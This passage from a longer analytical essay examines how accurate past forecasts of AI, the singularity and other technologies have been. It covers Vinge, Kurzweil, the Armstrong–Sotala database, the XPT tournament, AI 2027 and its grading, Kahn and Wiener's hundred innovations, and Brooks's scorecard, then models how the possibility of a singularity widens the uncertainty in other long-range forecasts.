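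The window from 2005 to 2030 is the best candidate for Vinge's actual prediction. He added it to avoid being "guilty of a relative-time ambiguity". People can repeat "within thirty years" every decade without ever being wrong, but 2030 is a fixed deadline. He also kept the thirty-year forecast, which is compatible with the window. Someone who gave the event a 70% chance by 2023 and a 95% chance by 2030 could have written both. The first forecast would have a poor Brier score of 0.49, because the event didn't happen by 2023, and the second is still unresolved.

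In 2030, scorers will also have to decide what counts as superhuman intelligence. Two of Vinge's four routes to it involve people working closely with computers, and he thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already "max any written intelligence test in existence". By that standard, superhuman intelligence existed before he published the essay. Vinge clearly meant something greater, but he didn't give a test for it. Scorers might disagree about whether a research team that relies on AI for most of its thinking is superhuman or just well equipped.

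Vinge was more specific about what people would see if the singularity were not coming. In that case, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further improvements required. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the middle of that decade, but chip makers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip, so the sign he described never clearly appeared.

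### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Famous failed predictions can't show how well people predict AI in general, because people picked them for having failed. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to avoid this bias by using a database of 257 AI predictions, which two researchers had compiled by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

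Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the forecaster's 50% date if there was one and the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. This makes the predictions comparable but loses the forecaster's uncertainty. Vinge's window, for example, becomes 2017, so his prediction would count as having failed nine years ago, although the window is still open.

About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecaster was writing. The fifteen predictions that had failed by 2012 followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala mention the cynical explanation that a forecaster who says "twenty years" gets credit for working on something important but will probably have retired before anybody can prove them wrong.

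They also tested the suspicion that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those put its arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The study's most striking result, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, was a mistake. It reported that 34% of 62 expert predictions and 39% of 33 others put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. But the published data didn't record who was an expert, as Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction. In that column, 62 entries were labeled "expert authority", which usually meant that the forecaster had given no reasons beyond an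 expert's intuition.

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* lists some of the consequences. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil were each counted as both experts and non-experts, because they gave reasons on some occasions and not on others. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AI, was counted as a non-expert, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

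| Who made the prediction | AI arrives in 10–25 years | AI arrives in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The cluster remains after the correction, but it is strongest among futurists and people trying to build AGI. The groups are small. Their predictions differ, which the original comparison had hidden, though the difference doesn't show that any group was more accurate. People who think AGI is close have more reason to spend their careers on it, so the researchers who know most about the subject may also have been the most optimistic to begin with.

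A similar bias affects who speaks in public, because someone who expects AI in 2150 has less exciting news and may not bother to write an article. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data, with 65 predictions left after duplicates were removed. It reports that surveys of similar people tend to give dates about a decade later than these public statements. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that such biases shift the experts' dates by decades in total.

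The early predictions that failed are probably an extreme sample of opinion at the time. The cleaned data contain only six predictions from before 1980, all made by people who expected AI sooner than the typical forecaster in the dataset did. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people. His results suggest that most computer scientists then did not expect human-level AI by 2014. They were right, but they are rarely quoted. The original database counted the whole survey as one prediction.

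### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil is unusual in having made enough dated predictions to calculate a success rate. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years in detail. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 127 (86%) correct or essentially correct.

Armstrong later asked volunteers to grade the same book. They judged roughly half of the predictions for 2009 right and half wrong. A larger group graded the predictions for 2019 after that year ended, and judged more than half of them clearly false.

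Much of the difference between Kurzweil's count and the volunteers' comes from how strictly they read him. His prediction that people would commonly have computers in their clothing and jewellery by 2009 looks right if judged by the products on sale, but wrong if judged by how many people wore them. The volunteers had less reason than Kurzweil to choose the generous reading, so their figures are probably more reliable. Being right about half the time would still be respectable for detailed predictions ten years ahead, many of which would have sounded odd in 1999. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh included the book in five case studies of famous AI predictions, and concluded from them that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement.

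This record is limited evidence about the singularity, because most of the predictions for 2009 concerned devices and how people would use them. Someone can predict smaller computers well without knowing when a computer will match a person.

Critics can also misquote Kurzweil. The archive attributes to him a prediction that computers would routinely pass the Turing test in 2019, and marks it as false. But Armstrong and Sotala quote him as writing that one of his "key (and consistent) predictions" is that a computer will pass the test by 2029. The archive seems to have attached a claim about 2029 to the wrong decade.

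### Forecasts that were too late

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various threats to humanity and answered short-term questions, including some about AI. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

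The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, but both groups' median forecasts had put this in the 2030s. AI also did much better than the groups expected on three standard tests.

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
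| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to the Olympiad result that occurred, which is a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. That is almost as bad as Simon's unqualified prediction in 1965, although he overestimated progress and they underestimated it.

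The statistician Jacob Steinhardt got a similar result when he commissioned forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and had thought some of the actual scores very unlikely. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself did best. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

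The superforecasters' usual caution may explain this. The tournament's organisers found that individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Those rules did well partly because most of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. A forecaster who habitually expects little change will do well on such questions but badly on AI tests. Caution can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same people expected clean-energy technology to improve faster than it did. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate.

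Opinion has moved a long way since the tournament. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that, in a survey afterwards, the superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. In the institute's 2026 panel, the superforecasters' median date was 2047, assuming AGI arrives this century. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the definitions differ and the people may too, but the change in wording is unlikely to explain the whole shift.

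The organisers found practically no correlation between how well people did on the short-term questions and the chances they gave to various disasters by 2100. Those who had predicted the test scores well were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others. The first of the tournament's questions about AGI itself to resolve, in 2030, is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

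### How the AI Futures dates moved

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project lists the median dates for AGI that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave at different times over several years. They use "AGI" to mean what their model calls top-expert-dominating AI.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
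| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo made the biggest change to his forecast before the table begins. In 2018 he gave machines a 30% chance of matching human intelligence by 2040, which implies a median estimate of around 2070. By November 2020 his median was 2030.

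Lifland's first median was much later than Kokotajlo's because he thought that people interested in AI safety were self-selected and expected AI too soon. That was a sensible precaution, since public statements skew the data. But his median then moved earlier five times in a row, counting two changes during 2024. Forecasters who can guess the direction of their next revision should make it now, so a run like this suggests that he was adjusting too slowly. In July 2022 he wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks.

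When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, even its writers thought human-level AI would probably not arrive by the end of 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Two of its forecasters then moved to later dates. One of them, Lifland, did so in July, after the group found errors in its model and evidence showed that AI was helping programmers less than he had believed. In December, the group released the AI Futures Model, which predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. The group wrote that improvements to the model had changed its views more than events in the world had.

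Several newspapers reported this delay as much longer than it was. They compared 2027, which had been the authors' most likely year, with a median from the new model. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median falls well after its most likely year, so this comparison would have shown a delay even if nobody had changed their mind. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years.

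The dates moved earlier again in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI dates also moved about a year and a half earlier. In August Kokotajlo moved his automated coder date again, to November 2027, and in November the group said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* points out that changes like these are easier to interpret than changes in a crowd's median, which can move just because different people are answering.

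A forecaster's revisions can reasonably go in both directions, and would be more suspect if they only ever went one way. The size of the changes is more concerning. A date that moves two years later and then two or three years earlier within twenty months isn't accurate to the year, even if it is given to the month. The forecasters' own ranges allowed for this. In August 2026, Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder ran from 2027 to 2070.

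The forecasts in the series also don't all predict the same thing. In August, Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had never settled whether they were predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Their supplementary materials implied the first, but some of the group had been assuming the second. They have now chosen the second, which may explain part of any difference between their old and new dates.

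Their model's most obvious miss is the speed-up at Anthropic. It gave less than a 4% chance to AI making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, which is the speed-up the group inferred from METR's report. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see something this unlikely happen about once in every 25 forecasts. Unlike the Olympiad question, this one hasn't been resolved, because the 1.7 is an estimate. If the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, the miss would be much smaller.

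### Grading *AI 2027*

Unlike a single date, a detailed scenario lets people check a forecast as events unfold. *AI 2027* described AI's progress month by month and gave figures for test scores, revenue and computing power.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compared the pace of real progress with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. If a quantity doubled in six months in the scenario but took twelve in reality, the pace was 50%. The paper put the overall pace at about 65% and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

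The individual results varied a lot. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario, but the company's value reached $500 billion some months later than predicted. Progress on time horizons was at 104% of the pace of a typical curve from the forecasters' 2025 model, but only 66% of the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

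The average also depends on how they calculated it. They first averaged within categories, such as computing power, and then across them. Scoring each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They decided against this because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which they thought less important. Their decision was reasonable, and to their credit, it lowered their score.

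In August they repeated the exercise and got 70% to 90%. Some of the change may come from dropping predictions that were out of date. These included the failed one about SWE-bench, but also some about computing power that had mostly been on schedule. The largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion. They also found that their account of mid-2026 was wrong about China, whose government had not, as far as they could tell, merged the country's AI projects into one. They were roughly right that Chinese AI would be about six months behind, since one measure put the gap at four months.

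By November, Lifland and colleagues had calculated that the real world was ahead of the scenario in one respect. If METR's figures are right, the 1.7-fold speed-up had come five months earlier than in the scenario. The speed-up matters more to the scenario than any test score because it is what leads to superintelligence, but it is also one of the hardest things to measure.

Outsiders have graded the scenario too. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the scenario's predictions for mid-2025 had come true about a month late, but noted that these were the easiest ones to check. *AI 2027 Tracker* gives every prediction its own page, with a verdict, the evidence on both sides, and what would change the verdict. This is more useful than an overall percentage, because a reader who disagrees with one verdict can see how it was reached and ignore it.

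The scenario attracted attention partly because of Kokotajlo's record. His 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* forecast the next five years, and Astral Codex Ten's introduction to the scenario joked that he "got it all right" before listing the exceptions. He had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't come. The forecast was still impressive, but many people were writing about the future of AI in 2021, and readers in 2025 were more likely to hear about those who had done well. His later predictions are a fairer test because people were already watching when he made them.

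### Why nobody has been too late yet

Until human-level AI arrives, a prediction of its date can be proved wrong only by being too early. A 1990 prediction that it would arrive in 2200 hasn't been proved wrong yet, but would be 170 years too late if it arrived in 2030. Because human-level AI doesn't exist yet, every predicted date that has passed was necessarily too early, so these failures aren't evidence that people always expect it too soon.

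The median of Armstrong and Sotala's 95 dates was 2030. If human-level AI arrives that year, the median will have been exactly right, even though about half of the predictions will have been too early and half too late. If it arrives in 2100, nearly all of them will have been too early. AI Impacts similarly notes that when predictions differ by a century, many must be wrong, but the collection may still be informative.

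The most damaging thing in the older record is that the predicted date stayed twenty years away as time passed, which suggests that forecasters weren't learning from events. The people who forecast AI most closely no longer show this pattern. Lifland's AGI date, for example, was 39 years away in 2021 and nine years away in January 2026. These forecasters are clearly reacting to something, though they may be overreacting.

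Forecasts of smaller milestones are better evidence of skill, since they can be wrong in either direction. Forecasters in 2022 underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey about 2025, which had mixed results. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%, but the AI companies' combined revenue was about twice what they predicted. These errors don't suggest a simple correction, such as taking five years off every date.

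People also tend to judge predictions before their deadlines. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that predicted AGI by 2027 and AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026. *How did Leopold do?* called the revenue figure his clearest miss, since the highest rate anyone had reached was $60 billion. A commenter replied that it wasn't yet April, so the deadline hadn't passed.

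Anthropic has said that it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027, which makes its prediction the next major one to fall due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for naming a date at all, but has to make the claim more precise before it can be tested, and concludes that it will probably prove wrong.

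## How accurate are long-range technology forecasts in general?

Forecasters have also spent decades predicting when other inventions would arrive, from lasers to human hibernation, and researchers have scored several large sets of these predictions. Success rates range from 14% to about 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a success.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

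In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A grade of 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and 3 meant that it hadn't happened yet. About 45% of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. This rule was fairly strict, since a forecast that seven experts graded 2 and one graded 3 would fail.

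The judges rated forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business among the highest, and forecasts of months-long human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives near the bottom. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the claims that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to happen. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, and would still have bet on some of these at five to one in favour. That implies a probability of up to 83%, so they must have given the main hundred higher probabilities. If this reading is right, they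 were far too confident.

### Getting the year right

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether events happened close to the predicted year. They allowed an error in either direction of up to 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 had to come true between 2007 and 2013, and one for 2020 between 2014 and 2026. About 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14% of those looking eleven or more years ahead, even though the longer forecasts were allowed larger errors.

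Of the nine features the researchers examined, only the forecast's method and time span made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen. Experts' forecasts had the largest share of predicted events that happened, whether or not on time. But the methods weren't applied to the same questions, so the experts may have chosen events that were more likely to happen.

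Fye and colleagues also found that predicted events were as likely to come early as late. This is better evidence than Isaac Asimov's predictions, from which Scientific American concluded that almost every new technology takes longer than science fiction writers imagine.

### Military technology in 2020

Forecasts of military technology were much more accurate in one study. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) of the US Army Research Laboratory collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020. The predictions came from five sources, mostly from the 1990s, including a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded them from 0 to 1, allowing partial credit, though not every scientist graded every prediction. The average grade was 0.76.

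This is far above 14%, but the two studies measured different things. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as a success if it existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even as a prototype that had passed its tests. A weapon predicted for 2020 that appeared in 2005 counted as a success, though it would have failed under the 30% rule. They also left out predictions that were too vague to grade or that they couldn't check from public sources.

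Other factors made the test harder. If a forecaster had written that something was possible given enough progress in research, Kott and Perconti changed this to an unconditional statement that it would exist. They published in 2018, so forecasts of technologies that arrived in 2019 got no credit. A perfect score was also practically impossible because the forecasters disagreed. One source said that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while two others expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft.

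As in Albright's study, information technology was easier to predict. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communication averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles.

Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they didn't count technologies that nobody predicted. A forecaster could score 100% by correctly predicting five minor gadgets, even after missing the invention that decided the next war. The other studies have the same gap, so even the best scores don't show that forecasters predicted the most important changes.

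### Three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics replied that such long-range forecasts are usually worthless. To find out how well thoughtful people predict the distant future, he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were famous for their stories, so they weren't being picked because their predictions had come true.

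Arb searched about a third of the three writers' nonfiction and graded each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. It also rated each one's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions at least thirty years ahead.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, leaving out ambiguous ones | Correct among those rated 4 or 5 for difficulty |
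|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be spread all over Mars by about 1983.

Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein bad. Those ratings seem fair, but the figures are little help in judging how well the three predicted dates. Most of their predictions had no clear deadline, so Arb generally assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. If ambiguous predictions count as misses, the success rates fall to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein.

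The choice of futurists matters too. Luu, who graded a different group on his blog, gave the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3%.

### Testing forecasts on past costs

Forecasts of a technology's price can be checked against recorded prices, so scoring them doesn't depend on judges agreeing about whether a prediction came true. Béla Nagy and colleagues in 2013, and later Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, used price data to test simple forecasting rules on many technologies. They took the data up to some past year, extended the trend, and compared the result with what happened next. Repeating this from different starting years shows how large the errors usually are.

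Nagy and colleagues compared several rules, including two well-known ones. Under the general form of *Moore's law*, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under *Wright's law*, it falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. The Model T Ford followed Wright's law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

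*Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes a summary of one test in which Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two rules usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so getting the same date from both adds little extra evidence.

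Farmer and Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), worked out how the errors should grow and checked this against data on 53 technologies. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a *random walk with drift*. Each year it changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. A forecast goes wrong because the shocks accumulate, and because the forecaster has to estimate the drift from limited data. If the shocks are independent and have a typical size of *K*, and the forecaster has *m* years of past changes, the variance of the error after *τ* years is

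K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from estimating the drift, since an error in the estimated yearly rate of change adds to the forecast error every year.

Suppose a device costs $100 today, its price has fallen by an average of 10% a year for twenty years, and the yearly shocks are typically about 10%.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 90% range | Top of range divided by bottom |
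|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $76 to $107 | 1.4 |
| 5 | $59 | $39 to $89 | 2.3 |
| 10 | $35 | $18 to $66 | 3.6 |
| 20 | $12 | $4.30 to $34 | 8 |
| 40 | $1.48 | $0.24 to $9 | 37 |

A forecaster who wants a date has to estimate when the price will fall to a given level, in this case $10. The central forecast reaches $10 after about 22 years, but there is a 5% chance that the price is below $10 after 14 years and a 5% chance that it is still above $10 after 38. This is the uncertainty for a technology that already exists, has a steady trend and has a threshold that everybody agrees on.

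### Trends, breakthroughs and adoption

Cost trends are relatively easy to extend because luck largely evens out over many small improvements, as in Li and colleagues' model of AI research. Breakthroughs are harder to forecast because they may depend on a single hard step, and there is usually no past data to extend. In 1967 a forecaster could plot the falling cost of computing but not progress towards human hibernation, because nobody had hibernated even briefly. Albright thought Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for computers and communication did well because steady trends in those fields were already visible at the time.

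Trends can also end. The economist John Kay points out that somebody who projected the historical pace of progress in materials, transport and medicine forward from 1966 would have expected far more progress than occurred. Electronics was the one large exception. Studies of past costs may also make technology look more predictable than it is, because only technologies that somebody managed to make and sell have a price history.

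A correct forecast that something will be possible doesn't show when people will use it. Kahn and Wiener expected automated grocery and department stores, which Kay says are feasible but unwanted. Asimov expected large solar power stations in deserts, and Scientific American attributes their slow arrival to economic and political obstacles. Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored adoption, reasoning that armies often start using a weapon only when a war requires it.

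The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks many bad forecasts come from confusing the stages of technology development and deployment. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer if one step is very hard. Deployment then takes more time. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he describes one of his own results from forty years ago, which took thirty years to start becoming practical and is now useful for drones and farm robots.

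### A sceptic who keeps score

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that some events would happen *by* a given year and that many more would happen *no earlier than* a given year. He marked a few "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

In the latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (mid-2026), Brooks scored seven predictions before their dates because he thought the outcomes were already clear. For example, he had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, was on course for about ten by the end of 2026, and he didn't think it could grow fivefold in a year. He had also predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales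 before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

Six of the seven were "no earlier than" predictions, and he judged all six correct. The other, that companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, was wrong. The scorecard's main weakness is that a "no earlier than" prediction is correct if the event comes late or never comes, so a sceptic who makes many of them will do well whenever progress is slow. Brooks concluded in January that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, which suggests that he could have chosen later dates and still been right.

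Brooks also grades his own predictions, and their meaning has shifted. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers anywhere they liked, even within a limited part of a major US city, before 2032. Waymo appears to offer this already. Brooks leaves the prediction open because Waymo's staff can give the cars instructions remotely, and he had meant cars that needed no such help. But he relaxed this rule for his prediction about 50 cities and let services like Waymo's count. If he did the same for the 2032 prediction, he would probably have to mark it as wrong by several years.

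The scorecard is still unusually useful, because Brooks fixed the wording in advance, explains each verdict and records what he missed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he says that he correctly expected a "next big thing" in AI no earlier than 2023 but had no idea that it would be large language models. He also didn't foresee that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions, would reach 582 launches eight years later. Unlike most forecasters, he even records a prediction he almost made. He admits that he nearly predicted when the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200, but decided that he didn't know enough about it.

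Brooks's most relevant prediction for a singularity is that before 2050 no robot will understand its own existence, or that of humans, the way a six-year-old understands humans. If AI matches top experts within a few years, as the AI Futures Project expects, many people will probably think he was wrong. He could reply that an AI might do an expert's work without this kind of understanding, and his prediction includes no test that would settle the argument.

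### Why the record is hard to judge

In 2019, Muehlhauser, who worked with Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, looked for studies of forecasts at least ten years ahead and concluded that he couldn't learn much from them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives seven reasons:

- **Vague wording.** A forecast from 1964 said that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A program that did well on IQ tests and nothing else might or might not count.
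- **Missing data.** A forecast from 1980 said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. It is fairly precise, but the available sources had no figures for exactly that year.
- **No probabilities.** Most forecasters didn't say how confident they were, or used words such as "likely", so nobody can check their calibration.
- **No baseline.** Researchers rarely know how well a simple trend, or a poll of educated people at the time, would have done on the same questions.
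- **Weak incentives.** Even in the best-known exercises, the organisers apparently never went back to check the forecasts.
- **Unclear causes.** Without a randomised experiment, it is hard to tell why one group of forecasters did better than another.
- **Doubtful relevance.** Past forecasters often used different methods and answered different kinds of questions.

The lack of a baseline is probably the most damaging of these for the studies above. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which was only about 4% too high. Population growth changes slowly, so that accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Without knowing how hard the questions were, nobody can say whether 45% is a good score for Kahn and Wiener or 0.76 a good one for the military forecasters.

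The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by giving experts precise questions with fixed answers, so that he could compare their accuracy with random guessing. Muehlhauser checked the figures and found that accuracy declined towards chance, but by less than he had assumed, though people often cite the work as showing that experts do no better than chance five years ahead. Very few of the forecasts for ten years or more had come due when Tetlock published his book in 2005, and the questions were mainly about politics and economics.

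### What carries over to a singularity?

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) use the history of such predictions to argue that forecasts of transformative AI rest more on beliefs about history than on technical knowledge. Their earliest example is the historian Henry Adams. In 1909, he extended the growth of coal output to technology and then to thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics' extrapolations have also been wrong. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

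They think everyone in the debate has to take a position on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far back in history forecasters should look, and whether innovation will outpace its bottlenecks. In their view, science can't prove the answers. They add that belief in AGI can help bring it about, because companies and governments that think it is inevitable will race to build it first.

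The point about belief is good, and it makes AI different from an eclipse or an earthquake. But the claim that the dispute isn't technical goes too far. The third question is close to asking whether the returns ratio is above 1, which economists have started to estimate, though not yet precisely. And a forecast of AGI by 2030 requires a few trends in AI to continue for about four years, not all technology to keep growing exponentially.

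That short span also limits how far the long-range record applies to current forecasts. A prediction made in December 2026 for December 2029 belongs in Fye and colleagues' short-range group. To count as a success under their rule, the event would have to happen within about eleven months of the predicted date, and well under half of short-range forecasts succeeded. This is a good reason to distrust a single date, but it doesn't justify adding ten years, since the errors went in both directions. Kurzweil's forecast of 2045, which he published forty years in advance, belongs in the long-range group. The same rule would count any date from 2033 to 2057 as a success, and only 14% of the forecasts in that group succeeded.

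It is less clear which kind of technology to compare a singularity with. AI is an information technology, the kind forecasters have predicted best, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about robots were also more accurate than most. But a transformation of the whole economy would also need new materials and transport, where forecasters have done worse. Past delays may not be a reliable guide either. Brooks's figure of ten to twenty years is how long human researchers take to develop an idea, and an intelligence explosion would replace those researchers. Anyone who uses his figure to argue that an explosion is impossible is assuming that it wouldn't speed up research. The figure is more relevant to the years before AI takes over research.

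The cost studies have a similar limit, because Farmer and Lafond's method assumes that the average rate of progress stays the same and only the shocks vary. An intelligence explosion would change that average rate. If one is possible, an error band calculated from past data is too narrow, because it leaves out the largest source of uncertainty. A forecaster can still use the band as a minimum. Predicting the date of a singularity should be at least as hard as predicting when the $100 device will cost $10, so anyone who looks 22 years ahead and gives a 90% range narrower than 24 years should explain why.

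## What does a possible singularity do to other forecasts?

A possible singularity adds uncertainty to every long-range forecast that it might affect, including forecasts that have nothing to do with AI. The law of total probability shows how much. If *O* is the outcome and *S* is a singularity before the forecast's date, then

P(*O*) = P(*S*) × P(*O* | *S*) + P(no *S*) × P(*O* | no *S*)

Suppose a planner wants to know whether a port city will have more than a million people in 2050. She thinks this is 80% likely without a singularity, and gives a singularity by 2050 a 40% chance. The no-singularity case contributes 60% of 80%, or 48%, to the overall probability. If she can say nothing about the city after a singularity, P(*O* | *S*) could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the singularity case adds between 0% and 40%. The overall probability is therefore between 48% and 88%.

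The gap between those figures is 40 points, the same as the chance of a singularity. Better data on births and migration could move both ends of the range but wouldn't bring them closer together. Choosing the middle, 68%, would assume that the city has an even chance after a singularity, and she has no evidence for this.

The range narrows if only weak unpredictability is true, because she can then say something about the aftermath.

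| Chance of a million people after a singularity | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 48% to 88% |
| 30% to 80% | 60% to 80% |
| 50% to 60% | 68% to 72% |
| 80%, the same as without one | 80% |

The range on the right is always 40% as wide as the one on the left. Some forecasts need no adjustment. If somebody sends a message in 2035 to a star ten light years away, no reply will arrive before 2050, because a superintelligence couldn't make the signal travel faster than light.

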